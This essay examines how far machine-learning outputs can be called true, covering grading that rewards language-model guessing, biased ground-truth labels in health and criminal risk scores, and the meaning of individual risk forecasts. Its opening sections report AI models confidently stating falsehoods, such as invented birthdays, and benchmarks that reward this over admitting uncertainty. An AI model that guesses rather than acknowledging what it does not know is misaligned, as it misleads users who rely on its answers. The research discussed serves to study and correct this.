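Most tests of language models give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason why the models state falsehoods so confidently. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. For example, a model that guesses an unknown birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

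They propose charging for errors. Under their rule a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.50 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.90 a penalty of 9. The first bank's lending rule has the same structure, with a threshold of 0.80 for its confidence in repayment.

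Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fairly helpful answer that contains made-up facts.

The effect on rankings can be large. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. The goal, according to *Introducing SimpleQA*, is for a model to get as many right as possible while giving as few wrong answers as possible. OpenAI's 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on it. The older o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini was slightly ahead on accuracy alone. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer only 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about a quarter of the time,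 compared with nearly half for the newer model.

The accuracy scores partly measured how willing each model was to guess, so o4-mini's higher score did not mean that it knew more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the research published in Nature. When the instructions didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would count. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

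Stating the penalty did not fully solve the problem. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time. The models declined to answer more often as the stated stakes rose, but not often enough. At the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

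The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. When the instructions didn't mention scoring, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, but it raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducts a point for each error.

These experiments show that grading can favour the less reliable version of a model. They do not show how much of today's false output results from such grading, because none of them trained one model on the old scores and another on the new. Kalai and colleagues describe an earlier cause, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to imitate the statistics of text. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should give false answers for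 at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every document was correct. Saying "I don't know" more often would avoid those errors, but it would make the model a less faithful imitation of the text. They conclude that a model that doesn't make things up should be poorly calibrated, if calibration means imitating the text faithfully.

The proposed remedy also has a practical limit, because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before answering. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong guess about a lift's weight limit could be dangerous. A test with a stated penalty doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish these cases by itself.

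Newer tests penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and business. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, where zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 put it behind Gemini 4 Carbon, with 54, and Claude Opus 5.5, with 48. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's other published figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. If each error instead subtracted 3 points, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

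Models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test in November 2025, the best model scored only slightly above zero. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores understate the progress since then.

Asking models how confident they are and checking their calibration does not give the same information. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, reports a calibration error of this kind, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question falsely, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and be perfectly calibrated. Applying a truthful two-outcome measure to the confidence a model reports in its chosen answer does not help either. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) showed that this stops being truthful when there are more than two possible answers,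 and worked out a correction.

Average accuracy can also hide inconsistency. Suppose one model always gets the same 95 of 100 easy questions right, while another has a 95% chance of getting each question right each time it is asked. Both average 95% accuracy. But if a tester asks every question ten times, the first model will get 95 questions right all ten times, and the second only about 60. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests for this kind of reliability. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%.

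As the threshold t approaches 1, the penalty for an error grows without limit, so it makes sense to answer only when certain. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use this strict standard in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, where they define a system as accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it declines to answer. They prove that if a system is accurate and people assume that it is, there are problems that those people can solve and the system can't.

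The proof adapts an argument of the logician Kurt Gödel. It uses a computer program that queries the system about whether the program itself will eventually stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A system that is never wrong can't answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can work this out, but the system can't give the correct answer without making it false. The program is contrived, and one such failure is enough for a system to fall short of human-level reasoning as Panigrahy and Sharan define it. The theorem therefore shows little about how often a careful system would have to decline ordinary questions.

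## Are the labels the truth?

Accuracy measures agreement with labels, so unless the labels are right, a high score doesn't show that a system is usually right. In the bank's table, a clerk may have typed a 1, for default, by mistake. A loan officer may have entered it because she thought the customer was bound to default. Or the customer may really have defaulted but repaid everything with interest a month later, though the bank only cares about getting its money back. A system could match all these labels and still mislead the bank.

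Engineers use the term "ground truth" for the labels they treat as correct. The term has a history in remote sensing, where one definition is information measured directly at ground level rather than interpreted from data gathered at a distance. It has a much broader meaning in machine learning, as Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. A ground truth can come from a measurement, an expert's reading, a crowd's vote or a simulation.

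### How people make labels

Even measurement, which looks the most direct, depends on which instrument someone chooses, where they point it and what they count. One team cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the ground without it and a later image with it. A recent crater in a place with no earlier image was therefore labelled "not fresh". Instruments can also err more for some people than for others. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, are less reliable for some skin types, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* reports that this has led to systematic racial bias in the readings.

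Experts supply labels when no instrument can determine them. A well-known machine learning practice dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using descriptions from a field guide. It labels every mushroom of unknown edibility poisonous and doesn't record which ones those were. That caution is sensible for a forager, but some of these mushrooms may be edible, and a system that correctly classifies one as edible will be marked wrong. In medicine, radiologists disagree with one another about the same scan, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of it.

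Using crowds is a cheaper way to label data. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset behind much of the progress in image recognition, by checking whether each picture showed a given thing. ImageNet includes only pictures on which enough workers agreed. A label chosen by majority vote doesn't show how close the vote was. A remark that three of five people find hostile gets the same label as one that all five find hostile.

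In a simulation, the makers know the right answer because they put it there. Researchers have added artificial nodules to real lung scans, for example, to test how well people and machines find them. Nobody can dispute where those nodules are, but unless they are realistic, a good score doesn't show that a system can find real ones.

### Why 92% was no more truthful than 74%

Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth results from choices like these and could have come out differently. One of their examples is a system that sorts images of the Martian surface into terrain types to help plan where a rover should land. By their account, it reached 74% accuracy with 14 types. The investigators then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader types, and a newly trained system reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say nobody can tell which set of labels is right without knowing what the mission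 planners need.

The developers' own summary differs in some details. *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme and colleagues, 2020) gives both figures for the final run of a single model, first with the full list of types and then with similar types grouped. The figures also measure overlap, which is stricter than accuracy. Overlap is the area that both the system and the labels assign to a type, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over all the types.

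Grouping labels can raise this score even when the system is no better at telling the original labels apart. Suppose a geologist labels 50 pixels as smooth bedrock and 50 as rough bedrock, and the system mistakes ten of each for the other. Of the 60 pixels that either the system or the geologist calls smooth, they agree on 40, so the overlap is 67%. It is also 67% for rough bedrock. If we now call both types "bedrock", the overlap rises to 100%.

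Most of the rise from 74% to 92% comes from merging types into broader groups, since the model mostly confused types within the same group. Whenever "rough bedrock" is correct, "bedrock" is correct too, so merging types can't lower the share of correct answers. With a single type called "surface of Mars", every answer would be correct, but the map would be useless. Similarly, a witness who says only that she saw a vehicle is less likely to be wrong than one who says she saw a red van, but she isn't more truthful.

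Still, the broader labels avoid implying more precision than the labelling can support. Barrett and colleagues point out that many of the surface types shade into one another, so any line between them is partly arbitrary. Some of the "errors" with the full list may be disagreements about where to draw a line that doesn't exist on the ground. However, the broader labels leave out differences that a planner might need.

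### Mistakes and opinions

Random mistakes in labels are the easiest to understand. Suppose a system classifies 90% of customers correctly, and clerks have mistyped 5% of the labels at random. The system's output matches the label when both are right (0.90 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05), so its measured accuracy is 86%. A perfect system would score 95%, while one that reproduced every typing error would score 100%.

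But mistakes are often not random. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined LinkedIn data in which an AI system had labelled jobs as remote or not, and checked the labels against a field from the employers. The labels distorted an estimate of the effect of remote status. Correcting only the remote jobs that the AI had missed brought the estimate to 0.153, against a true value of 0.150. These jobs caused most of the error because there were many of them and they weren't a random selection. The jobs wrongly labelled as remote caused little error because they resembled the remote ones. Researchers could not have learned this from the share of wrong labels alone.

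Other labels record somebody's opinion, like the human assessors' scores that trained SmartCredit. Sometimes a fact can show that the opinion was wrong. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) gives the example of a tumour, where a biopsy can show whether it is benign or malignant, whatever the doctor first thought. In other cases there may be nothing further to check. If people disagree about whether a remark is friendly, the label "friendly" may be true only in the sense that most of the annotators thought the remark was friendly.

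A system trained on opinions also learns their regular biases. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a formula for how much bias it learns. Suppose assessors of job applications score men half a point too high on average and women correctly. Nobody tells the system an applicant's sex, but names and hobbies give clues. If changing those clues raises the probability that the applicant is a man from 20% to 80%, a system that has learned the scores perfectly will add 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points, on top of any difference it would have learned from unbiased scores. If the same assessors provide the test labels, the extra 0.3 points will count towards its accuracy.

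### Cost in place of illness

A label can also be free of mistakes and opinions but record something other than what people want to know. A well-known case is a commercial system that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the system's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The system's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

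The system did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The scores were, however, well calibrated as forecasts of cost for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, trouble with transport or childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. People who can't get to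 a doctor cost little even if they are very ill, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation doesn't show how much a better label alone would help, because it chose patients by illnesses the researchers could see in the records, and a real system would have to predict those illnesses.

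The researchers also trained three new systems in the same way but with different labels. The table shows who each system placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

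A buyer who tested the three systems on cost would choose the first, which is the worst at finding illness. The industry compared products in roughly this way. A Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, had judged them by how well they predicted cost.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. They did not change the input variables or the training method.

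In September 2026, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argued that using cost as a measure would have passed a conventional validity check. It might well have passed a check on all patients together, since sicker people cost more on average. But comparing cost with illness within each group is also an ordinary check, and it exposed the problem.

A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tried to detect such a mismatch in advance by measuring how easily a system can learn about each group. When the researchers defined high risk by total cost, the measure differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients. When they defined it by predicted chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among patients at lower risk, however, the measure differed by race with both labels.

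An article in the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) still recommended projected cost as a practical proxy for clinical severity.

### Arrest in place of crime

American judges often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. A judge wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the available labels record whether the police arrested people again or courts convicted them. Arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do.

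Suppose the police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. Ann lives in the first and Ben in the second, and each was arrested twice last year. Ann probably committed about four offences and Ben about eight. Suppose also that people with a record average four offences a year, and that anyone above or below that average tends to move halfway back towards it the following year. We should then expect four offences and two arrests for Ann this year, and six offences but only one and a half arrests for Ben. A system that uses their neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for Ann, and a judge who reads its score as a forecast of crime will detain her instead of Ben, who is likely to commit more offences.

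Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that leaving out an input variable can give better predictions of crime. Under fairly simple conditions, this happens when, among people who are alike in all the other input variables, the variable goes with more arrests but less crime. The usual advice to give a system all the available data holds when labels differ from the truth only by random noise, but it can fail when the difference has a pattern.

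One study tested this on 25,918 felony cases from one US county. Nobody has a record of the crimes people actually committed, so the study simulated them under a range of assumptions. If people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record, a model with only age and past arrests predicted the simulated crimes better than one that also used location. It did worse if they offended sufficiently more. The data couldn't show which assumption was true.

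For patients, researchers could check the predictions against later illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two systems to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One system used only current health, and the other also used past costs and demographic details. The first found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many places the programme had.

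*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also contrasts health needs, which a hospital could measure in detail at some expense, with true offending, which is fundamentally unobservable. The hospital can therefore replace its label, but a court's advisers can only test whether a score remains valid under different plausible assumptions about undetected crime.

### What would make a label true?

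Högberg and colleagues describe labelling as "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective". A realist, who thinks that facts independent of us make labels right or wrong, can accept the first three adjectives but reject the conclusion that labelling is subjective. Who has a fever, for example, doesn't depend on where people chose to put zero on the thermometer. Högberg and colleagues themselves write that the Mars catalogue probably labelled some "genuinely fresh" craters as not fresh, which makes sense only if a crater's age doesn't depend on its label.

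They consider the view that datasets simply represent natural facts as well as possible, and reply that different choices would have produced a different ground truth. This is true, but it doesn't show that labels can't be false. A road map and a river map of the same county result from different choices, and both can be correct. But if someone compiling a dataset labels a harmless mushroom poisonous out of caution, that label is false.

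Realism helps less with choosing what to label. Even if every cost in the hospital's records had been correct, the system would still have overlooked sick people. Constructivists, who stress that people make ground truths for a purpose, are better able to notice this. Högberg and colleagues want developers to speak of "situated reliability", meaning that a system is reliable only in a given context. They cite a model trained on public MRI scans. Undocumented processing had made those scans artificially easy, and the model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

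They also reject the idea that more data would solve the problem, because somebody would still have to decide what to collect and how to label it. They answer the complaint that documenting all these choices is too much work by arguing that nobody can use the labels properly without the documentation. Their most useful proposal is to build several ground truths for the same task and compare the results. The table of costs and chronic conditions is a comparison of this kind.

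But constructivism can't explain by itself why that comparison counted against the cost labels. Cost labels are reliable for budgeting and illness labels for care. The hospital's mistake was to treat a low bill as a sign of good health. We can call that a mistake only if we accept that some patients with low bills were in fact seriously ill.

Pragmatists would judge labels by the consequences of using them. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, begin with illnesses whose causes doctors don't fully understand. American psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia much more often in Black patients with mood symptoms than in White patients with similar symptoms, and a system trained on their records would probably repeat the pattern. Lupus, an autoimmune disease, really is more common in people of African, Asian or Hispanic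 descent, so a system that ignored ethnicity might miss it. Because both diagnoses depend on criteria that doctors have agreed on, no test of the labels can reliably separate prejudice from real difference.

Starke and colleagues propose comparing a system that uses ethnicity with one that doesn't, to see which leads to better treatment results. If using ethnicity helps both Black and White patients, the ethnic distinction is useful and, in the pragmatic sense, true. They take this sense of truth from the American philosopher William James, by way of the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. For Chang, a statement is true in given circumstances if a coherent activity needs it. Wishful thinking can't make an activity coherent, because the activity has to work in the real world.

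This is a good test of whether to use a system, particularly where a diagnosis is partly a convention. It is weaker as an account of truth, because a false label can be useful. Labelling an unknown mushroom "poisonous" is useful even if the mushroom is harmless. It is also unclear whether a diagnosis that helps one group and harms another would count as true. Starke and colleagues would give priority to the worst-off patients, following a principle of Rawls's. We can use that principle to choose a system, but not to decide whether its diagnosis is true. They also accept that correcting the data may be enough for illnesses with a well-understood cause, such as type 1 diabetes.

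Judging by outcomes still requires true labels, because somebody has to record whether the patients got better. Starke and colleagues list symptom scales, patients' own reports and hospital stays among the outcome measures for schizophrenia. Hospital stays, like medical bills, depend partly on patients' access to care.

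## Can a forecast about one person be true?

A label records what happened to one customer, so it can be right or wrong about her. But suppose the bank's system gives an applicant a 30% chance of default. That forecast allows for both outcomes, so neither will show that it was wrong, and it is unclear what fact about the applicant could make it true.

People disagree about what even familiar forecasts mean. In *On Individual Risk*, the British statistician Philip Dawid (2014) describes a survey of pedestrians in five cities about the meaning of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". Several people in New York and Berlin thought three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. One woman in Berlin said 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day three times out of ten.

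### What 0.30 could be about

Dawid sorts interpretations of probability by whether they describe groups or individuals. The simplest group interpretation is a count, such as "Of 1,000 past customers with this income, 300 defaulted." That statement is true or false, but it is about other people. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk is different for each woman. She took the figure as a description of herself, but it seems to have come from a genetics company's website, which said that people with mutations like hers had risks of up to 87%.

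A second group reading defines probability as the share of positives in an endless series of identical trials. This suits a coin toss, but nobody can take out the same loan over and over in the same circumstances.

The individual readings do concern the applicant. On the personal reading, 0.30 gives the odds at which a forecaster would bet on her default. Two loan officers could offer different odds without either getting a fact wrong, and "30%" would be true only as a report of somebody's confidence. On the propensity reading, her situation has a tendency to end in default, as arsenic has a tendency to kill. That would make 0.30 a fact about her, but Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure such a tendency except by counting what happens in groups.

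Dawid thinks nobody should judge his forecasts by how well they estimate objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!" People who believe in propensities will disagree. But the bank couldn't check its forecast against her propensity even if she had one, so in practice it can only check its forecasts across groups of people.

### Which group?

A reference class is the group a forecaster uses to estimate a person's probability, and everyone belongs to many of them. Suppose 1,000 past customers had the same income as the applicant, and 300 of them defaulted. Of the 500 who, like her, had been in the same job for at least five years, 60 defaulted, compared with 240 of the other 500.

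A model that uses only income gives a loan applicant a 0.30 probability of default. A model that also uses job history gives her 0.12. Both models are perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the people given 0.30 defaulted, as did 12% of those given 0.12 and 48% of those given 0.48. A bank that refuses applicants above 0.20 would refuse her on the first forecast and lend to her on the second.

The two forecasts are compatible as statements about groups. Among people to whom the less informed model assigns 0.30, the better-informed model's forecasts vary but average 0.30, as 0.12 and 0.48 do here. The two forecasts conflict only if one is taken to mean that *her* chance is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.12.

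The 0.12 forecast is better because it uses more information, and the second model's Brier score is lower, at about 0.18 compared with 0.21. But that doesn't make 0.12 the true figure, because another fact could change it again. Suppose 50 of the 500 customers with steady jobs had recently moved house, and 18 of those 50 defaulted. If the applicant has just moved too, her figure rises to 0.36.

Perhaps the probability would settle on one value if we kept adding facts about the applicant. Dawid considers this possibility, which he calls "deep" risk, but sees no reason why it must happen. It would also be hard to test, because each new fact shrinks the group of people who match the applicant, until only the applicant is left. And if we knew everything, down to the position of each molecule, we might be able to predict even a coin toss, in which case every probability would be 0 or 1.

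Sometimes neither group is more specific than the other. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, but 60% of students fail statistics. A sensible forecast would combine the two figures to account for both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the exam, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that this problem, rather than the choice between interpretations of probability, is the real obstacle to forecasts about individuals. The loan case supports that view, because a banker who interprets probabilities as propensities and one who interprets them as betting odds both have to decide whether to look at job history.

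Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with a forecaster's probabilities for everybody and testing them against what happened, overall and in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. For a weather forecaster, one such subset is the Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these tests, their forecasts must move closer together as the record grows.

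This gives forecasts a standard of correctness, but only relative to stated information and only in the long run. A forecaster could change her figures for any finite number of people, including our applicant, and still meet it.

The bank can therefore truthfully say, for example, that about 30% of people with this income default. That would be false if the real share were 20%. The claim doesn't imply that repaying is the true outcome for that income and that defaults are errors. *Decisions* (2025), a set of course notes on machine learning, makes this point with Norwegians aged 85 to 89, about 61% of whom are women. If we know only someone's age, it would be nonsense to call "female" the true output and treat the men as noise.

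### How much should a system look at?

If the forecast depends on the input variables, somebody has to choose them. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, imagines a machine that is programmed with the correct moral theory and applies it perfectly. Three facts, A, B and C, could matter to its decisions, but it can detect only A and B. It will treat two cases that differ only in C as identical, and better reasoning won't help. Similarly, the income-only model can't distinguish our applicant from somebody who started a new job last week.

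Adding inputs has drawbacks, which Lundgren illustrates with a stock example from debates about self-driving cars. A car about to crash has to determine whether a pedestrian is a grandmother. It could estimate this from her apparent age and sex, but some grandmothers are young and some old women have no grandchildren. To do better, the car might need face recognition and a database of people's identities, and a fleet of such cars would amount to mass surveillance. More inputs also tend to make a system harder to understand, and they take time to process, which matters in a crash. Even harmless-looking inputs can reveal private facts. For example, researchers have used people's Facebook "likes" to predict whether their parents separated before the users turned 21.

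Lundgren concludes that we can't say how much information a machine should have without judging how much uncertainty is acceptable and what is worth giving up to reduce it. The bank can easily collect applicants' job histories, which most would gladly supply. Medical records and private messages might also improve the forecast, but many people would rather accept a worse forecast than hand those over.

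Another reason to stop adding inputs is statistical. Dawid points out that reliable forecasts are harder to make as the information becomes more detailed. He suggests that the law could specify which characteristics a risk assessment should use. A person could still appeal if the assessment left out something relevant to his case, but he would have to show why it mattered.

This would suit the baker with the burst pipe. A high forecast may be correct for bakers who had a bad spring, but it isn't a fair assessment of him once the bank has the plumber's bill. A forecast can be a fair statement about a person without using every fact about him, but the bank should say which facts it used and take account of relevant ones he has offered.

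### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can make different forecasts about the same person even when they use the same variables. Suppose each model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 applicants, so both are 90% accurate. They would agree about everyone if they misclassified the same 100 people, but would disagree about 200 if their errors didn't overlap.

Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime, and researchers also call it model multiplicity. When a bank refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, it is hard to explain to the applicant why the first model should decide. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability"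 for this problem.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens in a real setting. Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff consider its ratings in evaluations that inform parole decisions. The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases and built new models to predict whether a person would return to prison under a new sentence within five years. The result was 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

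Two of the 78 models, picked at random, gave the same prediction for 91% of people. This was much better than the worst case, because the models tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they weighted the facts quite differently. But all 78 agreed on only about 70% of people. Most of the other 30% were close to the line between the two predictions.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. On the test group, this rule was 71% accurate, compared with about 65% for a typical single model from an earlier stage of the research. It wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not return to prison, down from 43%, but missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%.

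Picking the lowest score makes sense where a high score leads to harsher treatment. In a hospital that offers extra nursing to high-risk patients, the same rule would deny help to the patients the models disagree about. The rule is a decision about who should get the benefit of the doubt, and it doesn't show which of the 78 models was right about a particular prisoner.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which looks at medicine, cites the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently wrong. But it adds that patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale changes unpredictably from one equally valid model to another.

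Newer papers examine what happens when people use the models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that when an organisation retrains or replaces its model, the same person may get a different decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research rarely tested whether such differences affect the people who make the final decision, and tests this in a field experiment in college admissions. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, proposes measuring how much similar models disagree about each individual. For our applicant, that measure would be more informative than the model's overall accuracy.

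### Making two forecasters agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that substantial disagreement of this kind need not last. If two models give very different probabilities for many people, the disagreement can show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it.

A method called Reconcile can be applied to the income example. It first finds everybody for whom the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin, say 0.05, and splits them by whether the first model's forecast is higher or lower. The first model gives everybody 0.30, and the second gives 0.12 to people with steady jobs and 0.48 to the rest, so the two groups are the people with steady jobs and those without.

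Next, the method compares both models with outcomes from new data. Suppose 12% of people with steady jobs default in the new data too. The first model's forecast for that group is 0.18 too high, so the method lowers that forecast by 0.18. This lowers the model's Brier score by the group's share of all applicants times the square of the correction, 0.5 × 0.18², or about 0.016. A second round raises the model's forecast for everyone else by 0.18. The two models now agree, and the first model's Brier score has fallen from 0.21 to about 0.18.

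This works because two averages that are far apart can't both be close to what happened. Each correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't go below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and colleagues prove that it ends with two models that differ by more than the margin for only a small share of people. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts about each person they use.

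In the example, the original 0.30 was correct for people with the applicant's income as a group, but it failed as a forecast for each of them individually once somebody proposed a model that could tell them apart. This partly answers Dawid's question of which group to use, because a group that exposes a large error gives both sides a reason to change their forecasts.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the method 4,517 times on pairs of models trained on five datasets, including data on credit and reoffending. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from hundreds to thousands. In nearly all cases, no substantial disagreement remained.

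But agreement doesn't make a forecast true, as Roth and colleagues stress. They compare two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. Weather records would look the same in both, so no method that relies on them could tell us which world we live in. Reconcile also stops as soon as the models at hand agree. In the loan example, neither model had data on who had recently moved house, so both would leave our applicant at 0.12.

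Small disagreements can still matter. If one model gives a person 0.19 and the other 0.21, they agree within the margin, but a bank with a threshold of 0.20 would lend on one forecast and refuse on the other. Behzad and colleagues mention an extension by other researchers that also makes models agree on what to do. They also found that with more than two models, the result depends on the order in which the models are reconciled, so some of the arbitrariness has moved from the choice of model to the choice of order. On one dataset, two orders led to final squared errors of 0.146 and 0.155.

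Even after two models are reconciled, they may still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who belongs to the 1% for whom this happens. The models' agreement about everybody else doesn't help him. The researchers admit that they can say nothing about his true probability, but because few people are like him, an institution can send these cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours the person. That is harder when 30% of cases are in dispute, as with the 78 prison models, which nobody had reconciled.

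### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike in the cases so far, a forecast can affect the outcome when a bank or a doctor acts on it. If a system predicts that a patient will need emergency care, and visits from a nurse prevent it, the warning will be recorded as a false alarm. If a bank charges a customer higher interest because she is predicted to default, the larger payments may cause the predicted default. If the bank refuses her the loan, it never finds out whether she would have repaid it.

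*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in medicine. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to everybody with a certain advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts that they have a poor chance of survival. The doctors then stop giving these patients radiotherapy, because it is burdensome and seems unlikely to help them. But fast-growing tumours may respond especially well to radiotherapy, in which case the doctors have withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited most.

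To see what happens to the model's record, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. The model gives those with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of being alive in six months and the others an 80% chance. The hospital then stops treating everyone whose chance is below 50%.

| | Everybody treated | Only patients above 50% treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
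| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Accuracy of predicting survival above 50% and death below | 70% | 85% |

Thirty more patients die, and accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. The model's score for ranking patients also rises, from 0.71 to 0.85 (random ranking would score 0.5). Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, because using it hurts a group of patients without lowering its measured ability to predict.

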